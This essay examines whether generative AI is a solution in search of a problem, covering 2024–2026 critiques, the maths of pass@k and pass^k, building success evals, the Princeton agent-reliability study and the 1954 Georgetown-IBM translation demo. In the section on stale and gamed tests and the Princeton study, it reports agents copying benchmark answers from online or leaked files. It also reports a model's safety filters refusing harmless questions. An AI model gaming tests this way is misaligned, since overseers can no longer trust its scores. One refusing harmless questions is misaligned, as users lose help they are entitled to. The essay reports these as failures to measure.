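# Is Generative AI a Technology in Search of a Problem? Demonstrations, Success Tests and Reliable Products

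## The complaint, the replies and the terms of the dispute

Generative AI systems produce text, code, images or actions from patterns learned in training data. Most people first used one through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. Google, Microsoft and others soon put similar models into search engines and office software. Developers have since turned much of their effort to agents, which are generative models that use tools over many steps to do things such as edit files or issue refunds.

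Generative AI systems look good in demonstrations, but people who then try them on their own work have often gotten less than they expected. By the spring of 2024, some disappointed users were calling the technology "a solution in search of a problem." That old phrase can mean either that nobody needs what the systems do, or that many people need it but the systems fail too often to be relied on.

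### The complaint in 2024

Axios' *Generative AI is still a solution in search of a problem*, from April 2024, collected the doubts of people who had tried the tools in good faith. Ezra Klein, a columnist at The New York Times, kept going back to a chatbot, but the habit did not stick. Axios complained that the most common argument for using the tools was circular, since it told people to start because everyone would soon be using them.

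In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, the software engineer Molly White, known for her criticism of cryptocurrency, compared AI tools to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern. She had made herself try them before writing. ChatGPT wrote her a short script to convert a list of blogs from one file format to another, and it worked once she filled in the file's location. A model that proofread her newsletter caught real mistakes along with a few imaginary ones. When she worked on a browser extension, her coding assistant suggested so much plausible but broken code that she switched it off. She worried more about the tasks AI did well, and asked why anyone should send an email that one person uses AI to write and another uses AI to read. She weighed the benefits against the electricity use, the badly paid workers who label training data, and the harm from fakes and junk text, and judged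 the trade a poor one.

The comparison Axios liked best came from the historian Margaret O'Mara, who had told the journalist Caitlin Dewey that AI gave her "a beaver-fur hat vibe". In the nineteenth century, North America had so many beavers that a large trade grew up to turn them into men's top hats. Trappers nearly wiped the animals out, and hatters switched to silk, which they could have used all along. In her comparison, companies with enormous resources were building powerful AI models because they could, and a market was growing to absorb them.

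Two months later the complaint reached investors. *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), a Goldman Sachs report, included an interview with Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research. Covello estimated that data centres, power supply and applications would cost over $1 trillion, and asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He pointed out that the early internet was cheap from the start, and that Amazon could undersell Barnes & Noble because it had no shops to maintain, whereas AI was replacing low-wage work with very expensive machinery. His own team had found that AI updated the historical figures in their company models faster than a person could, but at six times the cost. He said that basic summaries often came out as nonsense. He also thought the market was too confident that prices would fall, since only Nvidia could make the chips.

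The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor estimated in August 2024 that the price of a given level of capability had already fallen more than a hundredfold in eighteen months. That did not answer Covello's question about total spending, because a company that pays less for each answer can still spend more overall if it buys far more answers.

In the same Goldman report, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, tried to measure the need for AI by estimating how much it would raise productivity. He started from an estimate that AI could transform about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value. A study of computer vision suggested that automating only 23% of those would be cost-effective within ten years, which left 4.6% of all tasks. Savings on these averaged 27% of labour cost, and labour is only part of the cost of a task, so he calculated a productivity gain of at most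 0.66% over the decade, or 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are hard to learn. Goldman's Joseph Briggs forecast 9%, about seventeen times the lower figure. He expected costs to keep falling until more automation was cost-effective, and he counted the new work that displaced people would move into. The forecasts differ mostly because of assumptions that no test in 2024 could check.

Another of Covello's colleagues, the internet analyst Eric Sheridan, admitted that chatbots' false answers put the technology's wider use in question. He remained optimistic because, he said, nobody could watch the demonstrations at company events without getting excited.

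### Who makes the complaint in 2026

Covello has withdrawn a good part of his complaint. In Goldman Sachs' June podcast *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), he began with what he had got wrong. Consumers had taken up AI far faster than he expected, the technology had made "incredible progress", and the big cloud companies had raised their spending, though he had predicted that weak share prices would make them cut it. If anything, he had become more doubtful about the money. He said that most consumers use a free version and that businesses in many ways lose more on putting AI to work than they did two years earlier. For him the question is now whether those businesses make or save money with it. In 2024 he had guessed that investors might lose patience within 12 to 18 months if important uses did not appear. They did not, and he now allows another two years for an answer.

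The old headline reappeared almost word for word in November 2026, this time about agents. Olson (2026), in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, noted that agents had booked four rides and 500 food deliveries out of the 320 million trips Uber handled in the week of Halloween. The research firm Gartner had found that agents work best on narrow tasks such as matching invoices to purchase orders. If agents do well only where the rules are clear, Olson asked, why not use ordinary software, which is cheaper?

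Others base the complaint on their own experience or on the national accounts. DeLong, in *Rashomon-AI*, quotes a user who would gladly try the systems but cannot think of a use that would help. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that Apollo Global's chief economist sees no financial payoff for American companies outside the technology sector. At the start of the year Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, granted that agents had become impressive at programming but denied that anyone had built the equivalent for other work. His example was OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

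Salvaggio (2026), one of the critics, warns in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* that anyone who thinks critically about language models has a harder job now that companies sell them as systems that build things. Of the writers discussed here, only DeLong's user still finds no use for the technology. The rest argue about who profits and how far the success of coding agents will spread.

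### Need, dependability and how to test them

O'Mara's example of beaver hats isolates the claim about need, because the hats worked well but silk would have done. In their 2024 essay *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, Narayanan and Kapoor isolate the claim about dependability by imagining an AI travel agent that books the right destination 90% of the time. Plenty of people would like someone else to book their holidays, but a service that sends one customer in ten to the wrong city would fail.

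Different evidence counts against each claim. The claim about need weakens when people keep using a system after the novelty has gone, pay what it costs to run, and have no cheaper tool that does the same job. Large numbers of free users are weaker evidence, which is why Covello could concede that they existed and remain doubtful. A single success is not evidence against the claim about dependability, because the systems can succeed sometimes and still be undependable. Only repeated trials on users' actual work can refute that claim, and the success rate must be high enough given how serious a mistake would be. The required rate varies enormously with the job. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that advertisers and fraud investigators benefit from machine learning that is often wrong, since they need only an improvement on what they had before. But customers expect a consumer product to work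 every time, like other software.

People use terms such as "demo" and "benchmark" loosely, and much of the dispute comes from comparing a demo with a benchmark, or a benchmark with a deployment, as if they were the same kind of evidence.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration (demo) | A showing of a system on inputs that the presenter picks, usually in one successful run | A salesman scatters flour on a rug and vacuums it up |
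| Eval | A repeatable test with fixed tasks and a stated rule for scoring | A driving test, with the same manoeuvres and marking sheet for every learner |
| Success eval | An eval that asks whether a system does the job its users need, as opposed to whether it is dangerous | Washing twenty stained shirts in a new machine and counting the clean ones; checking the machine for electric shocks is a safety test |
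| Benchmark | A public eval that people use to compare many systems | The official fuel-economy test for cars |
| Deployment | Use by real users on real inputs, with consequences | A new driver's first commute in the rain |
| Augmentation | Use in which a person checks the output before it takes effect | A spell-checker underlines a word and the writer decides |
| Automation | Use in which nobody checks the output before it takes effect | A spam filter deletes a message that nobody has read |

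Most of the uses that Axios conceded in 2024 were augmentation. A programmer reads the suggested code, and a manager reads the meeting summary with some skepticism. The same model, with the same error rate, may be helpful when a person checks its output but a liability when nobody does.

This also makes the claim about need harder to assess. White had to check everything the tools produced for errors, so she used them only where errors mattered little. She then observed that the work they did well was often work nobody much wanted. That may be partly a fact about the technology, but it probably also follows from her sensible caution. When people keep an undependable system away from the jobs that matter, the jobs that remain make it look unneeded. A survey of what people use AI for cannot separate these two causes, but a success eval on an important job can, or can at least show whether dependability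 was the obstacle.

### The reply that it has found its uses

George Lee, co-head of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, has argued with Covello for years. He makes the optimists' case that people need time to learn what to do with any large technology. Axios recalled that it took years to persuade consumers that personal computers were good for more than spreadsheets and games. By that standard, generative AI has been quick. Lee compared public revenue figures and found that the model companies took about three years to reach a level that cloud-computing firms had needed 15 to 17 years to reach. He dates the real take-off of coding agents to the end of 2025. He sees extraordinary gains in output at new companies that founders organise around AI from the start, and he attributes the slower progress of large firms to old systems and settled habits.

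Coding also answers Olson's dilemma. She supposes that a task either has clear rules, in which case ordinary software can do it, or lacks them, in which case nobody can trust an agent with it. Much programming falls in between, because nobody can write down rules for producing a good program, yet a developer can run the result and see whether it works. When checking a task takes much less work than doing it, a system that fails fairly often may still be worth having.

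Lee acknowledges a weakness in his own case. He calls coding probably the best application of the technology because people can verify the output, and he expects other fields to be harder. People cannot test a legal memo or a medical opinion by running it, as they can a program. Many people also do not look for uses. Evans (2026), in *AI, tools and transformation*, observes that most people are not tool-builders and do not instinctively imagine doing their jobs another way. This helps to explain Klein's lapsed habit and DeLong's baffled user without assuming that the technology had no use for them. Someone else therefore has to find the uses and build products around them, which is slow work.

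### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor start from that slowness. They published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restated its thesis that September, describing a long causal chain from better models to effects on society. The chain has four stages: researchers improve a model, developers build products on it, users learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws change to fit. Each stage has its own speed limit, and improving models faster does not raise the limits on later stages. Air traffic control in the United States still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

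At the product stage, they stress reliability as the limit. A system that does a task correctly 90% of the time is capable but unreliable, and they doubt that the methods that got it to 90% will get it to 100%. Researchers can measure this gap, and the two have since worked on doing so with their Princeton colleague Stephan Rabanser. Their 2024 essay also names cost, privacy, security and the user interface as obstacles to consumer products. The interface is difficult because an assistant that books flights, for example, must let its user stop a mistake without interrupting so often that it saves the user no effort.

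They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects over a decade or more, so they are not sceptics in Covello's sense. As evidence of the lag, the original essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, while the technology assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, and that nobody can infer from it what kind of technology they are adopting. Electricity took decades to reshape factories, and a machine that can do any mental work might too, so an observer could not tell the two apart from the delay alone. The paper adds that the survey probably misses the heaviest users, and that software has already advanced beyond Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that turning models into products still takes a great deal of hand-built engineering. By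 2026 some companies wrote very little code by hand, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written about 90% of its own code.

The logical half of this objection seems right, but it weakens the theory less than the critic supposes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their claim concerns how technology and society interact. They admit it is weak enough to strike many readers as nearly a tautology, and they hold that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. If no news about models can count against the theory, then news about products and workplaces must be able to. The obvious place to look is programming, where adoption has been fastest. If the whole trade reorganises around agents within two or three years, the forecast of a decade or more fails there, even if hospitals change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their position, and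 their June 2026 essay on the subject is titled *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*.

### The hype cycle and the laser

Both camps appeal to history, most often to the "hype cycle" that Gartner has published since 1995. In *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, Stringham (2026) describes a new technology climbing to a peak of inflated expectations, dropping into a trough of disillusionment and then rising towards real productivity. The curve suits both camps because sceptics can say the trough has arrived and investors can wait for the rise that follows.

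Few technologies follow Gartner's hype cycle. The venture investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016, which named more than 200 technologies, and found that only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had moved through the cycle in roughly the expected order. The Economist estimated in August 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through gloom to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never climb out. Many others spread without a trough. So a slump in enthusiasm is poor evidence either that a recovery will follow or that the technology has failed. Even believers in the curve accept it selectively. *Yes the hype may burst, the future though is agentic* (dselz, 2026) accepts Gartner's placing of agents at the peak but rejects the trough that should come next.

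The phrase "a solution looking for a problem" is older than generative AI. After Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in California in 1960, his assistant Irnee D'Haenens jokingly described it that way. The joke was fair, since nobody had asked for a narrow beam of pure light, and physicists repeated it for years. But surgeons were using lasers on the eye before the end of 1961. Supermarket scanners came in 1974, and in the following decade lasers carried telephone calls through glass fibre and played music from compact discs.

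The label was accurate in 1960 but had no predictive value. It would have fitted virtual reality, the metaverse and blockchain just as well in their early years, and Covello could list those as technologies that drew heavy spending and found few uses.

The telephone network shows why the laser took so long. Engineers already wanted to send light through glass fibres by the mid-1960s, but the first small semiconductor lasers to run continuously at room temperature, in 1970, soon burned out. Laboratories spent much of the decade extending the lasers' working lives from hours to the years that a telephone company requires.

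## How repeated testing shows what a demonstration hides

A telephone company could learn how long a laser lasted by leaving it switched on. A generative AI system is harder to check, because the same request can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. The audience at a demonstration sees one run and cannot tell how many came before it.

### What one good run proves

If a system succeeds at a task 30% of the time, someone who films five attempts has an 83% chance of recording at least one success, because all five fail only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A system that succeeds 99% of the time would almost certainly produce a successful recording too. A viewer who does not know how many attempts the presenter made therefore learns very little about how reliable the system is.

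A single live take is better evidence, since the 30% system would fail it seven times in ten. But the presenter still chooses the task, so a system that can do only the rehearsed task will pass.

Demonstrations also tend to be short, which hides how errors build up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete five steps without a mistake 95% of the time, but fifty only 60% of the time. To complete fifty steps without a mistake 99% of the time, it could fail at only about one step in 5,000.

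This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. An agent that notices and repairs half of its mistakes will finish 78% of the fifty-step jobs, and one that repairs nine in ten will finish 95%. An agent can't undo some mistakes, though, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

People who test AI on programming problems often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. This suits programming because a developer can run every attempt against the same tests and keep one that works. An AI agent handling a customer's airline refund gets only one attempt. For work like that, Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, in *τ-bench* (2024), a paper introducing a benchmark for customer-service agents.

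If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The tester calculates these for each task before averaging over all the tasks, because two agents with the same average accuracy can behave very differently. For example, one agent might always solve the same 80% of tasks and always fail the rest, while another has an 80% chance of solving each task.

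| | Always solves the same 80% of tasks | Solves every task 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

The second agent is better for a programmer who can run it five times and test each result. The first is better for an airline, which can learn which requests the agent fails and send those to its staff. The airline could not predict which customers the second agent would fail.

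Nobody knows p in practice, so the tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimates in *τ-bench* use the number of ways to choose k runs out of the n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. If an agent succeeds in five runs out of six, there are fifteen possible groups of four runs, and five of those groups contain no failure. Its pass^4 is therefore 33%, although its pass@4 is 100%. Raising the observed success rate, five sixths, to the fourth power would give 48%. On average, that shortcut makes systems look more consistent than they are.

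### How many trials are enough

A system that passes every test may still fail sometimes. If it fails a fraction f of the time, its chance of passing n independent trials in a row is (1 − f)^n. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n independent trials with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

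A hundred clean trials therefore support a claim that the system works at least 97% of the time. A claim of 99.9% (three nines) needs about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 trials if one fails. The approximation does not hold for very small n, but the exact formula does, and it shows that one clean demonstration rules out only failure rates above 95%.

The trials must also resemble the real work. A team that runs thirty tasks a hundred times each has 3,000 results, but it has learned about only thirty tasks. Showing 99.999% reliability would take 300,000 trials without a failure, which few teams could run before a launch. Above roughly 99.9%, most of the evidence has to come from counting failures in live use.

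### How a team builds a success eval

The technical publisher O'Reilly describes how a team can get from a demonstration to a useful test, using a composite case drawn from several consulting jobs. An education company had a lot of course material, and someone there wrote a tool of about a hundred lines of code that answered questions from it. The team then tried different prompts and models and kept whichever seemed better. When the consultants asked whom the tool was for, the team readily said students, but it was much less sure how to tell whether the tool had helped one.

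To make the job testable, the consultants narrowed it to answering common questions about course content, timelines and instructors, with staff as the first users. The best test questions come from real users, who ask things that developers do not think of. For example, many people ask a tool like this which documents it can see, but few engineers prepare for that question, and such tools usually answer it very badly. This tool had no users yet, so the team wrote a few questions by hand and used a language model to generate more, about fifty in all.

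People who knew the courses then read the answers in a spreadsheet, marked each one helpful or unhelpful, and gave their reasons. The team sorted these reasons and found that the tool did well on course content and worse on timelines, so they knew what to fix next. A team that doesn't read the answers can test only for the failures it has already imagined.

The reasons also help a team to write pass criteria. Two markers may disagree about whether an answer is "helpful", but both can check whether it "gives the date in the current timetable". Software can then do some of the marking. In this case it compared each new answer with one that an expert had accepted, checked whether the tool had found the right documents, and recorded cost and speed. When the software rejected an answer because it was unlike the accepted one, a person checked whether the answer was wrong or only worded differently,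 and the team adjusted the thresholds. A careful team would also have people check some of the answers that the software passed, particularly if the grader is itself an AI model, since AI models also make mistakes.

The team in the example built its test set by generating a hundred exchanges and keeping only those the experts accepted. This would remove the questions the tool had answered badly, making the test easier than the tool's actual job. An expert could fix this by writing a good answer to each of those questions and putting them back in the set.

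The team reruns the whole test after every change, because a new prompt that fixes the timelines may make the answers about content worse. Once the tool is in use, the team adds each new kind of failure to the test.

### Stale and gamed tests

Success evals can become less useful over time. Users start asking new things, and a team that has adjusted its prompts for months to pass the same hundred cases may have improved at little else. Agents can also pass by taking shortcuts. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a language model to help them read the logs. Many agents had looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data, and copied the answer from there. After paying for the runs, the researchers also found that one scaffold (the prompts, tools and control code around a model)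 had leaked data about the airline tasks in τ-bench, and they threw out its results.

These are real problems, but they are mostly reasons to maintain a test. A team can keep some cases private, change the names and dates in others, replace those that every system passes, and read the logs as Kapoor and colleagues did. Even an old test can still catch a change that breaks something that used to work. A team without a test has to judge by demonstrations, which are much easier to game. The objection is stronger against a company that advertises its score on its own private test, because outsiders cannot check the questions or the pass mark.

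### The Princeton study of agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 questions they took from GAIA require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and each has a short answer that must match exactly. People usually get more than 90% of GAIA questions right. In τ-bench, the agent does customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's rules and changes bookings in a database, and it passes if the final database is correct.

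The airline test had 50 tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers and unclear instructions. The Princeton group compared results on the other 26 with results on the full set. Accuracy was much higher on the 26 clean tasks, and the agents also looked better at judging their own work. An agent that is confident in a correct solution will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so bad answer keys do not explain why agents vary from run to run.

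The researchers ran every task five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero where they could control it. They had a model write five new versions of each task's instructions, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users produce. In some other runs they made one tool call in five go wrong, usually with a timeout or a server error, and in others they renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They took their four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and split them into twelve metrics.

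| Dimension | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and cost about the same | Outcomes vary; agents choose similar actions but change the order; costs vary widely, especially on GAIA |
| Robustness | Accuracy under tool faults, changed formats or reworded instructions, as a share of normal accuracy | Most agents cope with faults and formats; rewording still hurts many of them |
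| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher on the tasks the agent gets right (discrimination), and a score that combines the two | Calibration has improved; discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents break rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm that could do | The newest models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

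The main consistency metric is deliberately separate from accuracy. For each task it is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

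Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The researchers suspect that a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and so varies more between runs.

Princeton's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists the results for each agent. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent scores 0.54 on discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than chance, so its confidence would be almost useless to a manager deciding which of its results to check.

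Some of that narrow range comes from how the researchers built the score. Robustness, which makes up a third of it, was already between 0.84 and 0.99 and had little room to grow. The weakest agent scores 0.80 on outcome consistency, higher than most of the others, almost certainly because it fails the same tasks every time. The separate metrics are better evidence than the total. They support the claim that consistency and discrimination have improved slowly, but they also show that calibration and safety have improved noticeably.

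The researchers have corrected the study since publishing a first draft in February 2026. Their old consistency formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported consistency scores from 30% to 75% when they announced the draft in *New Paper*. The averages on the corrected dashboard range from 55% to 87%, though it also includes some newer models.

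They also found three ways for agents to reach the GAIA answers. Agents could open a file containing them, some folder names revealed which benchmark it was, and copies of the answers were online. Other mistakes had made the agents look worse than they were. For instance, a missing software component had caused every spreadsheet task to fail. After closing the leaks and adding four newer models, Princeton still found accuracy rising much faster than reliability. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 79.5% accuracy and 0.84 consistency on one benchmark, and 62.8% and 0.61 on the other, presumably GAIA.

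### How the Princeton researchers could be wrong

When they announced the draft, Rabanser and colleagues gave three reasons why they might be wrong to expect poor reliability to hold agents back. One is that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they settled the list before running any experiments. The paper adds that consistency is not always desirable, for example in a brainstorming tool, which should produce different ideas each time. The experiments also cover only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and better scaffolds might change the results.

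Accuracy might also rise so high that the pattern of the remaining failures stops mattering. If an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, few users will care whether the failure was predictable. The researchers accept this in principle, but they think an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. Their own test could not confirm such accuracy, because with 26 airline tasks run five times each, even a perfect score would show only that the agent's failure rate was probably below about 2%.

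Finally, reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. In February, the researchers estimated that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect progress to follow that line, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, a pattern that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls the "march of nines". If they are right, scores will rise quickly at first and then seem to stall, even though the work continues at the same pace. Two years of results are not enough to show which forecast is right.

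### Easy questions, sixteen times over

The newest models in the Princeton study came out in the spring of 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, all newer than those, on questions that most people find easy. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

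The Google researchers wrote 136 questions and three close variants of each, 544 in all. They put each one to a model six times and calculated the chance that four answers to each of the four versions, sixteen in total, would all be right. The best five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When all sixteen answers had to be right, the average for those five fell to 86%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models tested fell from 68.7% to 18.6%.

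Small differences on a single try became large when every answer had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra to 29.4 points behind. About 4 of those points came from safety filters that refused harmless questions. Kelly and colleagues counted these refusals as failures because they think a model should not refuse such basic questions.

GPT-6.2 Astra behaves much like the agent that always solves the same tasks. Its pass@4 on single questions was 97.9% and its pass^4 was 97.5%, so nearly all its errors were on questions that it got wrong every time. If the same number of errors had fallen at random, it would have got all sixteen answers right only about 70% of the time. Weaker models were more erratic. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

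These results are more hopeful than Princeton's, partly because the measures differ. A model that becomes more accurate will usually have a higher pass^k, whereas accuracy doesn't count toward Princeton's consistency metric. The score for sixteen right answers rose from 49.7% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% with Claude Fable 5.2. The tasks also differ, because these need only a single short answer without tools, and an agent has many more chances to go wrong on a long job.

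Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer did little to reduce them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used more reasoning, its score for sixteen right answers rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on arithmetic and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about images.

The test exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers included only questions that at least one of a small panel of models had got wrong. They published a fifth of the questions and kept the rest private so that developers cannot train on them. A Google model graded the answers. A rival company's model reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged that about 3% of them might have been right, but nobody reported a similar check on the answers marked right.

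People found the questions somewhat harder than the name suggests. The researchers had four people try the original version of each question and dropped the question if fewer than three succeeded. On the remaining questions, the volunteers were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models on one try. They worked without tools and spent about a minute on each question, and many of their errors were slips. The researchers did not ask anyone to answer sixteen in a row, but if those slips fell at random, a typical volunteer would get them all right only about one time in five.

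## Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

Translation was one of the first tasks other than arithmetic that people tried to give computers. The American mathematician Warren Weaver suggested it in 1947. It soon became urgent because of the Cold War, when American officials wanted to know what Soviet scientists were publishing and few of them could read Russian. The early systems followed rules that linguists wrote by hand and learned nothing from data, so they were not generative AI. But one of them made the front pages in 1954, and in 1966 a committee published a thorough evaluation of how well later systems worked.

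### The demonstration in New York

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards in Latin letters and fed them to an IBM 701 computer. Within seconds, a printer typed out English translations, including "The quality of coal is determined by calory content" and "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), called the output "easily readable English".

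Leon Dostert, who had organised the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, ran the project from Georgetown University. He went to the first machine translation conference in 1952 as a sceptic and left thinking that a small working experiment would be more useful than further theory. His colleague Paul Garvin picked the sentences and wrote the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them.

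The historian John Hutchins reconstructed the system in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, using Garvin's later account and newspaper reports. The demonstration used just over sixty sentences, mostly short statements about organic chemistry. The system had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, counting word stems and endings, which covered only the vocabulary of those sentences. Reporters preferred the dozen or so sentences on general subjects, and only twelve sentences in all appeared in print.

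The press release acknowledged that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. Dostert called the event a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. In the same release he forecast that machine translation in important fields might be an accomplished fact in "five, perhaps three, years". He told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM promised a computer designed for translation on about the same timetable. Kenny (1954) told readers of the Christian Science Monitor that the machine could potentially store hundreds of thousands of words, but storage did not address the difficulty of choosing between them.

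### How the rules worked

Garvin split some Russian words into a stem and an ending. Each dictionary entry had at most two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. One code selected the rule to apply, and rules triggered by neighbouring entries checked the others. The simplest rule printed the first English equivalent. The rest checked for a particular code on a nearby entry, then chose an equivalent, swapped the order of two words or left something out.

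Hutchins works through a sentence that many newspapers quoted, "Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu".

| Russian entry | English equivalents | What the program checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Nothing | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal, angle | The code on the ending that follows, -a | angle |
| -a | of, (blank) | Whether the stem before it had a code for "leave blank"; it did not | of angle |
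| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | Nothing | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation, the relation | The code on the ending of the next word | the relation |
| -yem | by | Whether there was a "leave blank" code before it; there was not | by the relation |
| dlyin-, -i | length; of | The same | of length |
| dug-, -yi | arc; of | The same | of arc |
| k | to, for | The code on the next stem | to |
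| radyius- | radius | Nothing | radius |
| -u | to, (blank) | The same "leave blank" code; k had it | (blank) |

The output was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius". The last check stopped the program from printing "to" twice. The check on *ugl-* impressed reporters most, and Newsweek (1954) explained how the program used the ending to decide whether the word meant coal or an angle.

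Other choices had much less to do with Russian. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears", "is", "represents" and several other things. Garvin allowed it two meanings, "appears" and "constitutes", and the program chose between them by a code on the word before. He gave the name Vladimir the code for "appears" because one of his sentences was "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". He gave "law" and "understanding" the code for "constitutes". A sentence saying that Vladimir is the director would therefore have come out as something like "Vladimir appears director". In "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", the program chose "constitutes" because of the code on "compounds", which is not the subject of the verb.

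The codes did not record which words were nouns or verbs, or which words belonged together. A linguist who added a word had to give it codes that worked with every word that might appear next to it. No sentence was negative, asked a question or had more than one clause. Russian has no word for "the" or "a", so a translator has to supply them, and Garvin mostly avoided sentences that needed them.

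The program could have handled more chemistry with a bigger dictionary, but only if every sentence followed a pattern such as "X is produced out of Y". Hutchins concludes that the general sentences worked only because Garvin had written entries for them. He does not call this fraud, since the program really ran and the press knew how small it was. He contrasts it with a 1961 demonstration in England by Ariadne Lukjanow, who had left Georgetown to start her own company. She showed excellent translations from the Soviet newspaper Pravda, but her group refused to try any other Russian text.

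The demonstration raised money, which was what Dostert most needed from it. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) provided about $400,000 at first and nearly $1.5 million later for a project of more than twenty researchers at Georgetown. The researchers studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them. A Soviet team that had read about the experiment made a better start. It recorded each word's part of speech in the dictionary and kept the grammar separate, so it could add new subjects without rewriting everything.

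### The ALPAC report

By 1963 the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been funding machine translation for about a decade. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) assessed whether the systems met the agencies' needs, and whether they did so better or more cheaply than human translators.

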